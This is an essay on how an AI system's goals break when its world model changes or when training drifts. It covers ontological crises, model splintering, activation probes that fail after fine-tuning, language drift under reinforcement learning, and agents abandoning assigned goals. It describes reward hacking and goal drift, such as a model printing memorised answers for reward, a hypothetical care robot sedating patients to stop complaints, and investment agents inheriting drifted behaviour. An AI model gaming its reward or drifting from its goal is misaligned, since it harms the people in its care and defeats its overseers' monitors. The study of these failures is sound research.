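*D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the second set of probabilities equals the first, and grows as the second gives less probability to outcomes that the first expects. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two terms for observations, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows his explanation.)

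The names of the states don't affect this, so a new state can't inherit a goal just because someone gave it the same label as an old one. De Blanc imagines doing the translation in advance, from one model that the programmer understands to every other model the agent might come to accept. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

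### Five squares instead of four

His worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc searched for the best maps by making small improvements from random starting points. The search sometimes got stuck on inferior solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

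| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave square 4 a utility of 1 and the other squares 0, so its translation is the bottom row. In that row, the new right end has a utility of 1 and every other square has 0, as most people would expect.

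De Blanc's paper translates only this goal, but the same matrix can translate others. The goal of standing on the second square, for example, becomes the second row, which gives utility 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. An agent with this goal will go to the second square if it can, but it would rather have the middle square for certain than a 50% chance of the second square and a 50% chance of ending up at one end.

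The half value arises because the old second square was one step from the left end and two from the right, and no square in the longer corridor is both. The new second square is one step from the left end, and the middle square is two steps from the right. If the programmer chose the second square because it was next to a door on the left, the translation is correct. If the programmer wanted the agent two steps from a stove on the right, the agent should stand on the middle square, and the translation ranks the two squares in the wrong order. These were the same goal in the four-square model, so the programmer had no reason to say which one they meant.

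The new ends map cleanly to the old ones because the agent can observe when it is at an end. If φ matches the new right end to the old right end with probability *p*, the term for observations adds −log *p* to the total, which is 0 only when *p* = 1. The squares between the ends all look alike, so matching them to any mixture of the old second and third squares adds nothing to that term. Only the effects of moving can distinguish these squares, and those effects differ between the old and new models. In the real corridor, a step right from the middle square always leads to the fourth. Simulating that step through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.36, and the right end a probability of about 0.5.

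A goal of standing anywhere except the ends translates very well. Its translation is the sum of the second and third rows, which is 1, apart from rounding, for all three squares between the ends. Goals that distinguish between states that look the same to the agent cause the trouble.

The care robot has a goal of this kind. Suppose its old model has two states, "in pain", in which the patient always complains, and "free of pain", in which the patient never does. A better model adds a third state, in which the patient is in pain but too heavily sedated to complain. The term for observations is lowest when φ matches this third state entirely to "free of pain", since neither produces complaints. The translated goal would then rate a sedated patient in pain as highly as one free of pain. The terms for actions might count against this match, because a sedated patient starts complaining once the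 drug wears off. But the method scores a match by how well it preserves the robot's predictions, and whether a silent patient is comfortable may have little effect on those.

### Concepts that split or merge

When several new states all match one old state, de Blanc's formula gives each of them the full value of the old one, which may not be what anyone wants. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses such cases in *Rescuing the utility function*. The article imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. It recommends the default rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X. Under this rule, they would continue to value warmth, now understood as the motion of particles, rather than despair that there is no real heat.

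The rule would be less helpful if these people had also counted the "heat" of chili peppers as warmth. They might decide that there are two valuable kinds of warmth, or that the peppers should never have been counted. They can learn from physics that the two are different, but not which to keep.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* finds the same difficulty in a goal chosen for its precision. The goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the agent's first model represents each atom as a token numbered by element, with carbon as 6. The utility function then counts the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. When the agent discovers nuclear physics, the natural translation of a 6 is an atom whose nucleus has six protons. This includes carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons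 and weighs more. The first model did not represent neutrons, so the original goal does not specify whether carbon-14 counts.

Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. People who are used to valuing whole human minds learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of those parts. Everyone could agree on the size of a chimpanzee's frontal cortex and still disagree about what people owe chimpanzees. Redrawing the boundary of a category that matters to a goal is therefore partly a decision about values, even when it looks like a purely factual update.

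Such changes can happen without new physics. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it found a new theory of matter.

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, uses the broader term "model splintering" for these cases. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he defines it as the breakdown of the features or concepts underlying a goal, and gives the disappearance of the ether from physics as an example. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to carry a concept over to the new model.

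Armstrong's slides, *"Generalised" models*, include the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose loyalties could support the same choices until Yugoslavia broke up. Another example can be illustrated with a robot that has learned to sort blue, glowing, furred eggs containing vanadium from red, dark, smooth cubes containing palladium. The robot then encounters an object mentioned in the slides, a red, dark, furred egg containing vanadium. It matches the cubes in colour and darkness, and the eggs in shape, texture and metal. Every rule the robot could have learned gave the same answers for the old objects, as with the coin and the end wall in CoinRun, but the rules give different answers for this one.

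Some goals carry over easily to a more detailed model. For example, a goal about the pressure in a tank carries over from the ideal gas law, which treats all gases alike, to the van der Waals equation, which allows for differences between their molecules. A goal has splintered only when there are several reasonable ways to carry it over and they give different results in cases the agent may meet.

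Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* begins with an AI that has learned, from situations people labelled with rewards, to make people happy. If smiling stops being a reliable sign of feeling happy, he says, the AI should clearly pursue the feeling. For less obvious cases, he suggests relying on people's preferences about how to extend their values, such as preferences for consistency, simplicity and respect for the individual. If those preferences are also ambiguous, he suggests that the AI use a conservative mix of the possible extensions.

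Suppose the care robot learns that "pain" covers both a sensation and the suffering it causes, and that drugs can relieve one without the other. Drug A relieves the sensation in 90% of patients and the suffering in 40%. Drug B relieves the sensation in 40% and the suffering in 90%, and drug C relieves each in 70%. One conservative rule is to choose the drug whose worse figure is highest, which is C. This protects patients if the robot has no idea which part matters. But if the patients care only about suffering, as many people might say on reflection, C helps 20 fewer patients in every hundred than B.

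Concepts can also merge. Someone might revere the morning star and dread the evening star, then learn that both are the planet Venus. If φ matches Venus equally to each, and the old utilities were 1 and −1, the new utility is 0. The person would become indifferent to Venus, though other responses are possible. A merger does no harm when the old concepts had the same value, as the two middle squares did for an agent that only wanted to avoid the ends.

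### Concepts with no referent

De Blanc's method cannot show that a concept matches nothing. If φ left an old state without any match among the new ones, a simulation of the old model through the new one would never enter that state. The divergence would then be infinite if the agent's actions can lead to that state in the old model, so the best map always gives such a state a match.

This is a serious defect if the old model contained something with no counterpart in the new one. Suppose a family believes that their ancestors' ghosts knock on the walls when angry and are quiet when content. The new model has no ghosts, but it does have water pipes that knock in cold weather. The method would match angry ghosts with knocking pipes, so an agent that wanted the ancestors to be content would try to stop the pipes from knocking. Demski, in his post on *The Pointers Problem*, asks for a translation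 that fails gracefully in such cases instead of falling back on the best match available.

He also explains why simply dropping the ghosts isn't enough. In his version of the example, the happiness of ancestral ghosts is central to people's morality and is their reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might react in one of three ways:

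- They could drop the explanation and keep the values, so that lying and murder are still wrong.
- They could drop every value they had explained by ghosts, and keep only such things as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- They could keep some of the values and drop others, perhaps by asking what they would have come to care about without the belief.

If people already had settled views about what to do in a world without ghosts, an AI that understood them well could follow those views. Demski thinks the hard case is one where people don't trust their own reaction and would want to think it over carefully, perhaps with help, before anyone took it as evidence of what they really value.

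Arbital considers similar options for people who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and that this fluid made warmth good. They could give up on warmth, value whatever most resembles caloric (perhaps electricity), or return to the feeling about warmth they had before they heard of caloric and work out what it should attach to now. The article favors the last option when an explicit theory rests on a factual mistake, and applies the same approach to someone who equated goodness with God's commands and then stopped believing in God.

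None of these options is incoherent, and an agent that has completely stopped valuing warmth, or that now values particle motion, has no wish to change. Arbital therefore appeals to the intuitions of someone who is still undecided, and argues that it would be strange to end up caring about nothing just because the world has parts. This is persuasive for people, who still enjoy warmth whatever they believe about it, but an AI system may have only the explicit theory. If eighteenth-century doctors had built a care robot and told it to keep the patient's four humours in balance, its goal would have referred to nothing once it adopted a modern model of the body. It could have looked for the nearest equivalent, such as some balance of chemicals in the blood. To pursue the doctors' underlying aim instead, it would have had to know that they wanted the patient to get well.

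### What each remedy costs

One way to avoid a crisis is to define the goal in terms of observations, which remain the same when the agent changes its theory. AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising the readings on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects the approach because designers care about what the agent does to its surroundings, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. Arbital adds that an AIXI given the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds could arrange for something to show pictures to its webcam. For the care robot, a goal of this kind would be to hear no complaints, which it could achieve by sedating the people in its care.

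Another way is never to change the ontology. Arbital describes a variant of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms and counts diamonds in them. In the real universe, this agent will have to explain the results of quantum experiments using classical atoms. Its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer made of those atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and its effect on our universe is hard to predict. Giving quantum universes a probability of zero has the same effect on the agent's behaviour as not caring about them.

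Kosoy's fixed ontological model avoids the giant computer, because her agent could use an interpretation map to accept quantum physics. But if the fixed model contained ghosts, learning that ghosts don't exist could never change what the reward refers to.

A third approach is to find the old concept in each new model by its structure. De Blanc's map is one way to do this, and Arbital suggests another, which is to write a description of the object and search for whatever fits it. Carbon might be described as anything made of six of one smaller thing, six of another and six of a third, with bonds to four similar objects at the corners of a tetrahedron. The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed. The designers would have to guess how future models will represent matter, and the models would have to be in a language people can read, which rules out arbitrary computer programs.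 Gaps in the designers' knowledge also carry over into the description. The carbon description requires six neutrons, so it would exclude carbon-14 even if nobody intended that.

The agent could instead learn how people revise their values. De Blanc suggests studying what people do in an ontological crisis, and Demski thinks that people's own standards should decide whether an AI tracks a concept like depression or discards it. This makes sense because these are partly questions about values, which comparing two models can't settle. But people don't revise their values in one consistent way. Arbital notes that Christian theology seems to have contributed to the movement against slavery, so a rule that discarded every value with a factual mistake in its history might discard the belief in equal rights. Keeping people's explicit theories, however, would preserve many incoherent or cruel ones.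 Asking people which result they prefer wouldn't settle this either, since the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little later generations admire a glorious death in battle.

Finally, the agent could stop and ask, most obviously when two reasonable translations of its goal lead to different actions, as they would for the agent told to stand on the second square. That agent could choose between them after one question about the door and the stove. Arbital points out that the agent also needs a concept of the people it should ask. If its goal defines programmers as made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may be unable to find any programmers.

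A commenter on the article thought that this objection applied only to agents with hand-written definitions. An agent that learned what a programmer is from its observations can use the same method to find programmers under a new theory, and its beliefs about what the word refers to will probably adjust along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter suspected that the problem came in large part from the diamond example, which tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter's argument seems to be a strong objection to the story about lost programmers, because today's systems learn nearly all their concepts from data. It doesn't help with carbon-14 or the chili peppers, where the agent can find every candidate and still not know which one its designers would choose.

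Asking also requires people who can understand the question. Armstrong wants an AI to check with people at first, and to continue on its own once the questions are beyond them. A nurse could tell the care robot whether to relieve the sensation of pain or the suffering. If the robot's next model replaced both concepts with forty unnamed variables, the nurse could only judge the robot's explanation of them, and a mistake in that explanation would carry over into her answer.

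## How further training and stronger optimisation change what a goal pointer selects

Pointer drift is a change in what a goal pointer selects when nobody has altered the pointer. It can make a goal go wrong even if the AI system has not adopted a new theory of the world. Drift can happen when developers compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run, fine-tune it for a new customer, train it further by reinforcement learning, or give it more time to search for a plan.

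Suppose the care robot's designers state its goal both as a sentence and as a concept direction, and both work when the robot arrives on the ward. A year later, the robot sedates patients it would once have treated. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Further training has moved the robot's concept of pain to another direction in its activations, so the old direction now picks up less of it.
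- The robot has learned from records in which staff write "comfortable" for anyone who is asleep, so the same word in its instructions now covers sedated patients.
- The concept is the same as before, but a faster planner now compares thousands of plans instead of ten, including some that the concept was never trained to judge.
- The robot can still tell who is in pain and what its instructions require, but it copies the habits in another robot's shift notes.

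In the last case, the pointer still selects what it always did but the robot fails to follow it, so only the other three cases are pointer drift. The designers need to know which case has occurred, because a new concept direction won't help a robot that is copying bad notes.

### When a concept moves

Suppose a probe measures pain along one direction, and patients in pain score 2 standard deviations higher on average than other patients. A common measure of a probe is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient in pain higher than a random patient without pain. Guessing gives 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, this probe has an AUC of 0.92.

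An update then rotates the concept by 53 degrees. The groups are still 2 apart along the new direction, but along the old one the gap shrinks to 1.2 and the AUC drops to 0.80. The probe still gives every patient a score, so the problem isn't visible in its output.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open language models, froze the probes, and tested them again after up to twelve kinds of update. Compression, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, did little harm. The probes' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, and never below 0.70. After fine-tuning, it fell by 0.05 or more in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method, and below 0.70 in about 14%.

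The damage also depended heavily on the concept. These figures cover all the updates together:

| What the probe detects | Median loss of AUC | Cases that lost 0.05 or more | Cases below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe requests, as against safe ones that resemble them | 0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

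Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may be one reason those probes degraded most. But fine-tuning on refusals hardly affected the probes in the last row, so training a behaviour doesn't always displace the related concept.

In most cases the concept had moved rather than disappeared. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss in a sample of 42 cases. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map that converts each new activation into an approximation of the old one, and applies the old probe to the result.

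Of 216 cases in this test, 105 needed no repair, and the map restored the other 111. The standard for "restored" was lenient, since a probe only had to recover half its loss or rise above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.69 would have passed at 0.71. Typical results were much better. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and probes for harmful requests ended slightly above their original level. When Duan fitted the map to mismatched pairs of activations, it made the probes worse, so the repair depends on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

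A pointer that consists of a list of neurons may be more fragile. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) tracked which 5% of neurons responded most to each of 169 elements of Python, such as the for loop, throughout the original training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For the 16 elements whose grammar dictates a next token, the model's errors at those tokens had stopped falling after the first 4% of training. But for all 169 elements, the set of neurons that responded most was still changing at the end of training.

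Wilam then removed neurons from the finished model. Removing the current carriers raised its prediction error by 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons (a nat is a unit of information). Removing the carriers identified at the 4% mark raised it by only 0.14 nats more, too little to distinguish from chance. Only 14% of those earlier carriers were still carriers. Yet linear probes identified the elements from the activations with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at all three stages tested. Wilam considers the best-supported explanation to be that many sets of neurons can do the same job, and the model drifts among them during training.

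This is a problem for Byrnes's plan, because the high value could stay attached to neurons that no longer have much to do with human flourishing. But the evidence comes from the original training run of one model, and later fine-tuning is usually much shorter.

Reinforcement learning may cause smaller changes. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from a language model and twelve later versions of it, so that each feature refers to the same direction in all of them. They measured the overlap between two versions as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one. Over 600 steps of training on mathematics, the overlap with the original model fell gradually from 1.0 to 0.716. If the two sets of active features are equally large, they still share about 83% of their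 features.

Most of the change was in late layers. The largest change in any feature's average activity was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned arithmetic symbols and layout, such as breaks between steps. Adding them to the original model raised the share of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. The training mainly taught the model to present its answers as the grader required.

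A goal pointer may not be safer in an early or middle layer, because the probes in Duan's study lost accuracy at most depths after fine-tuning, and one method did the most damage in the middle. Du and colleagues also measured only how active each fixed direction was, and a direction could stay just as active but come to represent something else. The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best for steering towards it, so a repaired probe doesn't guarantee a working steering vector.

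### When a word changes its meaning

The care robot could keep using the phrase "free of pain" after the phrase has come to mean something else. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training language models to reason, makes this possible. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program rewards it only if the answer is correct, regardless of what the words in the reasoning mean.

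Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove several theorems about this. They measure language drift as

LD(π) = E[*D*(*P* ‖ π)],

where π gives the model's probabilities for each combination of reasoning and answer, *P* gives the probabilities for human writers, and E averages over prompts. *D* is the same divergence that de Blanc used to compare models.

Their first theorem is that this kind of training permits unlimited drift. For example, a model could always write the reasoning a human would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. If this model is mixed with the original in the proportion *n* to 1, then as *n* grows, the expected reward never falls, but the probability of ordinary human reasoning approaches zero, so drift is unlimited. A second theorem is that drift has a finite limit under supervised fine-tuning,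 in which a model learns to imitate complete written solutions. This is because a model that drifted too far would give the solutions in its training data very low probability, which would raise its training error.

The proofs assume that every possible text has nonzero probability, that texts have a maximum length, and that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They count as training any sequence of models in which the score never gets worse. As Sullivan and Koller say, the proofs therefore show that drift can happen under such training, but don't show that the training causes it.

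According to the third theorem, loosening any limit on language drift allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep a model's reasoning readable without giving up some performance, but their measure of drift covers the model's answers as well as its reasoning. Suppose human writers answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model that reasons exactly as they do answers it correctly 99.9% of the time. The model's drift is 0.37 nats. If it becomes correct 99.9999% of the time, its drift rises to 1.06 nats, even though its reasoning hasn't changed.

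Sullivan and Koller reply that if people would reason their way to a wrong answer, and a model gives the same reasoning but the right answer, then the meaning of the reasoning has changed. That may be true of problems people usually get wrong, but it is much less convincing for a model that only makes fewer slips. They haven't yet tested this theorem in an experiment.

The experiments compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on school mathematics, using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Other language models tried to guess the final answer from part of a solution, without seeing the question. By this test, solutions from the Llama and Gemma models were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

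Sullivan and Koller had predicted such a difference. The original Qwen model could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to learn something new. A comparison of only three models is weak evidence about the cause. After reinforcement learning, separate Llama runs were also worse at predicting answers from each other's reasoning, as were separate Gemma runs. This suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

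These results don't directly measure changes in meaning, because reasoning that is hard to follow may still use every word in its usual sense. One solution comes closer to showing such a change. In the problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30% discount. The trained model wrote that the cost of the dog was $100, took off the discount, and correctly gave the price of the grooming as $70. "The cost of the dog" had come to refer to the cost of the grooming. This could just be a small model's mistake, but the reward didn't encourage the model to correct the phrase. Sullivan and Koller also cite work from 2020 in which word meanings shifted while language models learned to play communication games with one another.

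The care robot might similarly write "keep the patient settled" in its working notes and then plan from them. If its reward came from the charts, "settled" could gradually come to include sedation without lowering that reward. The nurses could still read the notes, so a legibility test wouldn't catch the change.

### When search goes beyond the concept

A planner that compares more plans can reach a worse outcome even if the concept it uses never changes. Suppose a concept direction gives each plan a score *S* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is the plan's true quality and *E* is an error. *V* and *E* are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, so the average plan has quality 0. A plan with score *s* has an expected quality of *s*/2, because *V* and *E* have the same distribution and add up to *s*.

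Searching more plans then improves the expected quality of the highest-scoring one, even though its score overstates that quality. If the robot searches 100 plans, the highest-scoring one has an average score of about 3.5 and an average quality of about 1.8.

Now suppose that one plan in a hundred involves something the concept's training didn't cover, such as an unfamiliar sedative, and that the errors in these plans' scores have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. Such a plan with score *s* has an expected quality of only *s*/101, because nearly all the variation in these scores is error. The table shows the expected quality of the highest-scoring plan.

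| Number of plans compared | All errors small | One plan in a hundred has a large error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

In the last column, comparing 1,000 plans gives a much worse result than comparing 10. The winner among 10 plans is usually an ordinary treatment. When the planner compares 1,000, about ten plans have large errors, and the winner is nearly always one of them. Its score averages about 15, compared with about 2.5 for the best of 10, so designers who watched only the score would think the planner had improved greatly.

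Errors with heavier tails can remove even the small gain that is left. When quality is normally distributed and independent of the error, the expected quality of a plan with score *s* is

E[*V* | *S* = *s*] = −*m*′(*s*)/*m*(*s*),

where *m*(*s*) is the probability density of scores and *m*′(*s*) is its slope. For normal errors this gives *s*/2 again. If the density of large errors falls only as fast as 1/*e*², then *m*(*s*) also falls as 1/*s*² for high scores, and the expected quality is about 2/*s*. A plan with a score of 10 has an expected quality of about 0.2, and a plan with a score of 100 about 0.02. In the limit, the planner selects for nothing but error.

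The example assumes that errors are unrelated to quality. If sedation hides pain without relieving it, the plans whose scores are most inflated by error may be worse than average, and further search could do real harm. A very high concept score also takes the system outside the cases in which the score was meaningful, as does a request for a return that nobody ever achieved.

Similarly, when Luo and colleagues trained robots against learned scores, the robots opened the wrong drawer more often. Optimisation can also find unintended solutions when the score contains no error. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, a program rewarded correct answers in the required format. The model learned to print the answers to its training problems without any working, so its responses to them shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high. On new problems it still wrote solutions of normal length.

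### When an agent stops following the goal

An agent can also abandon a goal partway through a task without a change to its weights. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment firm. They instructed a language model to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then used emails and news stories to push it towards the opposite goal, without explicitly telling it to change.

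Arike and colleagues score goal drift by how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, the four models they tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. They also found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the transcript got longer.

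Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which hardly drifted over 30 rounds. They then asked these models to continue from a transcript in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

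In another version, the agent had to pursue low emissions for a while and then switch to profit. Most models that took over from GPT-4o mini spent new money on profitable companies but kept the low-emission shares it had bought. They had evidently identified both the profitable shares and the current goal.

This is the main reason not to read these results as a change of concept. If "profit" had come to mean "low emissions", the models would have spent the new money on low-emission companies too. Training can't have changed the concept either, because the models weren't trained during the experiment. But Arike and colleagues avoid claims about the models' internal states, and words can take on special meanings within a long conversation. Experimenters could test for this by stopping an agent partway through and asking it to sort unfamiliar companies by profitability. If it sorted them correctly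 but kept investing in the wrong ones, it would be failing to follow the goal despite understanding profitability.

Some of the apparent drift may have come from instructions that left it unclear whether to sell shares already held. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the whole budget, including those shares, had to serve the goal, GPT-5 mini went from frequent lapses to almost none. Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the instructions were to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first, most models recovered from a bad transcript. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be simpler than managing investments, but the models might also have already leaned towards one of the two goals.

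### What each remedy covers

Refitting the pointer after every update corrects for a concept that has moved, but it doesn't protect against stronger search, because even a perfectly fitted direction has errors on plans unlike those used to fit it. If a word's meaning has changed, the designers can reword the instruction, but they first have to find out what the system now takes the word to mean. A map fitted without labels can't improve on the old pointer. If the old direction responded to grimaces, a good map will preserve that response.

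Freezing the model keeps its concepts from moving and prevents training from changing their meaning. Duan's results suggest that developers can still compress a frozen model at little risk if they check a few probes afterwards. But the robot would never learn about new drugs, and a hospital would eventually have to replace it. Every model in the simulated investment firm was frozen, but freezing the weights doesn't limit how many plans a planner compares or what a robot reads in another robot's notes.

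Limiting optimisation addresses the harm from stronger search. In the example with occasional large errors, the planner could choose at random from the top tenth of plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. The expected quality would then be about 1.2 however many plans it generated, compared with 0.2 from taking the highest-scoring of 1,000. But if large errors turn out not to occur, this method sacrifices a lot of quality, because the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans would have had a quality of 2.7. To decide whether to limit optimisation, designers would have to know something about the rare errors, and they can learn little about these from ordinary cases.

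Penalties that keep a model close to its original behaviour also limit optimisation, and may slow changes of meaning. They are least useful where the original behaviour was already poor. Sullivan and Koller mention that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made a model's reasoning more readable by rewarding it for staying in one language, and that this reduced its performance somewhat.

Checks with people can in principle catch all four failures, but people can't repeat every check after every update. Duan trained a predictor to identify, before an update, which probes would get worse. When only 30% of cases could be checked, using its ranking to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in probe performance than simpler selection methods did. Its advantage over a simple lookup table was smallest on a language model it hadn't seen, so a new system would need broader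 checks at first.

More ordinary measures are useful when an agent understands its goal but doesn't follow it. Designers can write more explicit instructions, start a new conversation instead of continuing a long one, and inspect transcripts before passing them to another agent. The care robot could receive a plain list of each patient's condition and medication at the start of a shift, without the previous robot's account of its usual practice.

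### Noticing that a new pointer has found the wrong concept

Suppose engineers fit a new "free of pain" direction after an update and test it on 1,000 patients, 20 of them sedated. The direction classifies every other patient correctly but classifies all 20 sedated patients as free of pain. If 14 of the sedated patients are in pain, its accuracy is 98.6% overall but 30% on sedated patients.

The engineers should count such near misses separately, as with the robots that opened the wrong drawer. The test cases for pain would include sedated patients, patients who never complain, and patients who groan in their sleep without being in pain. To get independent labels, a specialist could examine some of the patients, or nurses could wait until the drug has worn off and ask them what they remember, though some drugs also affect memory.

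Comparing the old pointer with the new one can reveal cases nobody thought of. Engineers can run the old and new models on the same records, find the patients on whom the two pointers disagree most, and ask a specialist to judge those cases. If the disagreements mostly involve sedated patients, one of the pointers is probably faulty. But two pointers can agree because they share a mistake, so it would help to fit several new directions from different groups of patients and examine the cases on which they differ. A flaw in one group's records might not appear in another's.

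A disagreement between the old and new pointers doesn't show which is right. The update may have taught the robot to separate pain from drowsiness. The new direction is then better than the old one, and mapping back to the old activations would lose that improvement. If the update has instead taught the robot to separate the sensation of pain from the suffering it causes, this is a small ontological crisis, and someone has to decide which of the two the goal was about.
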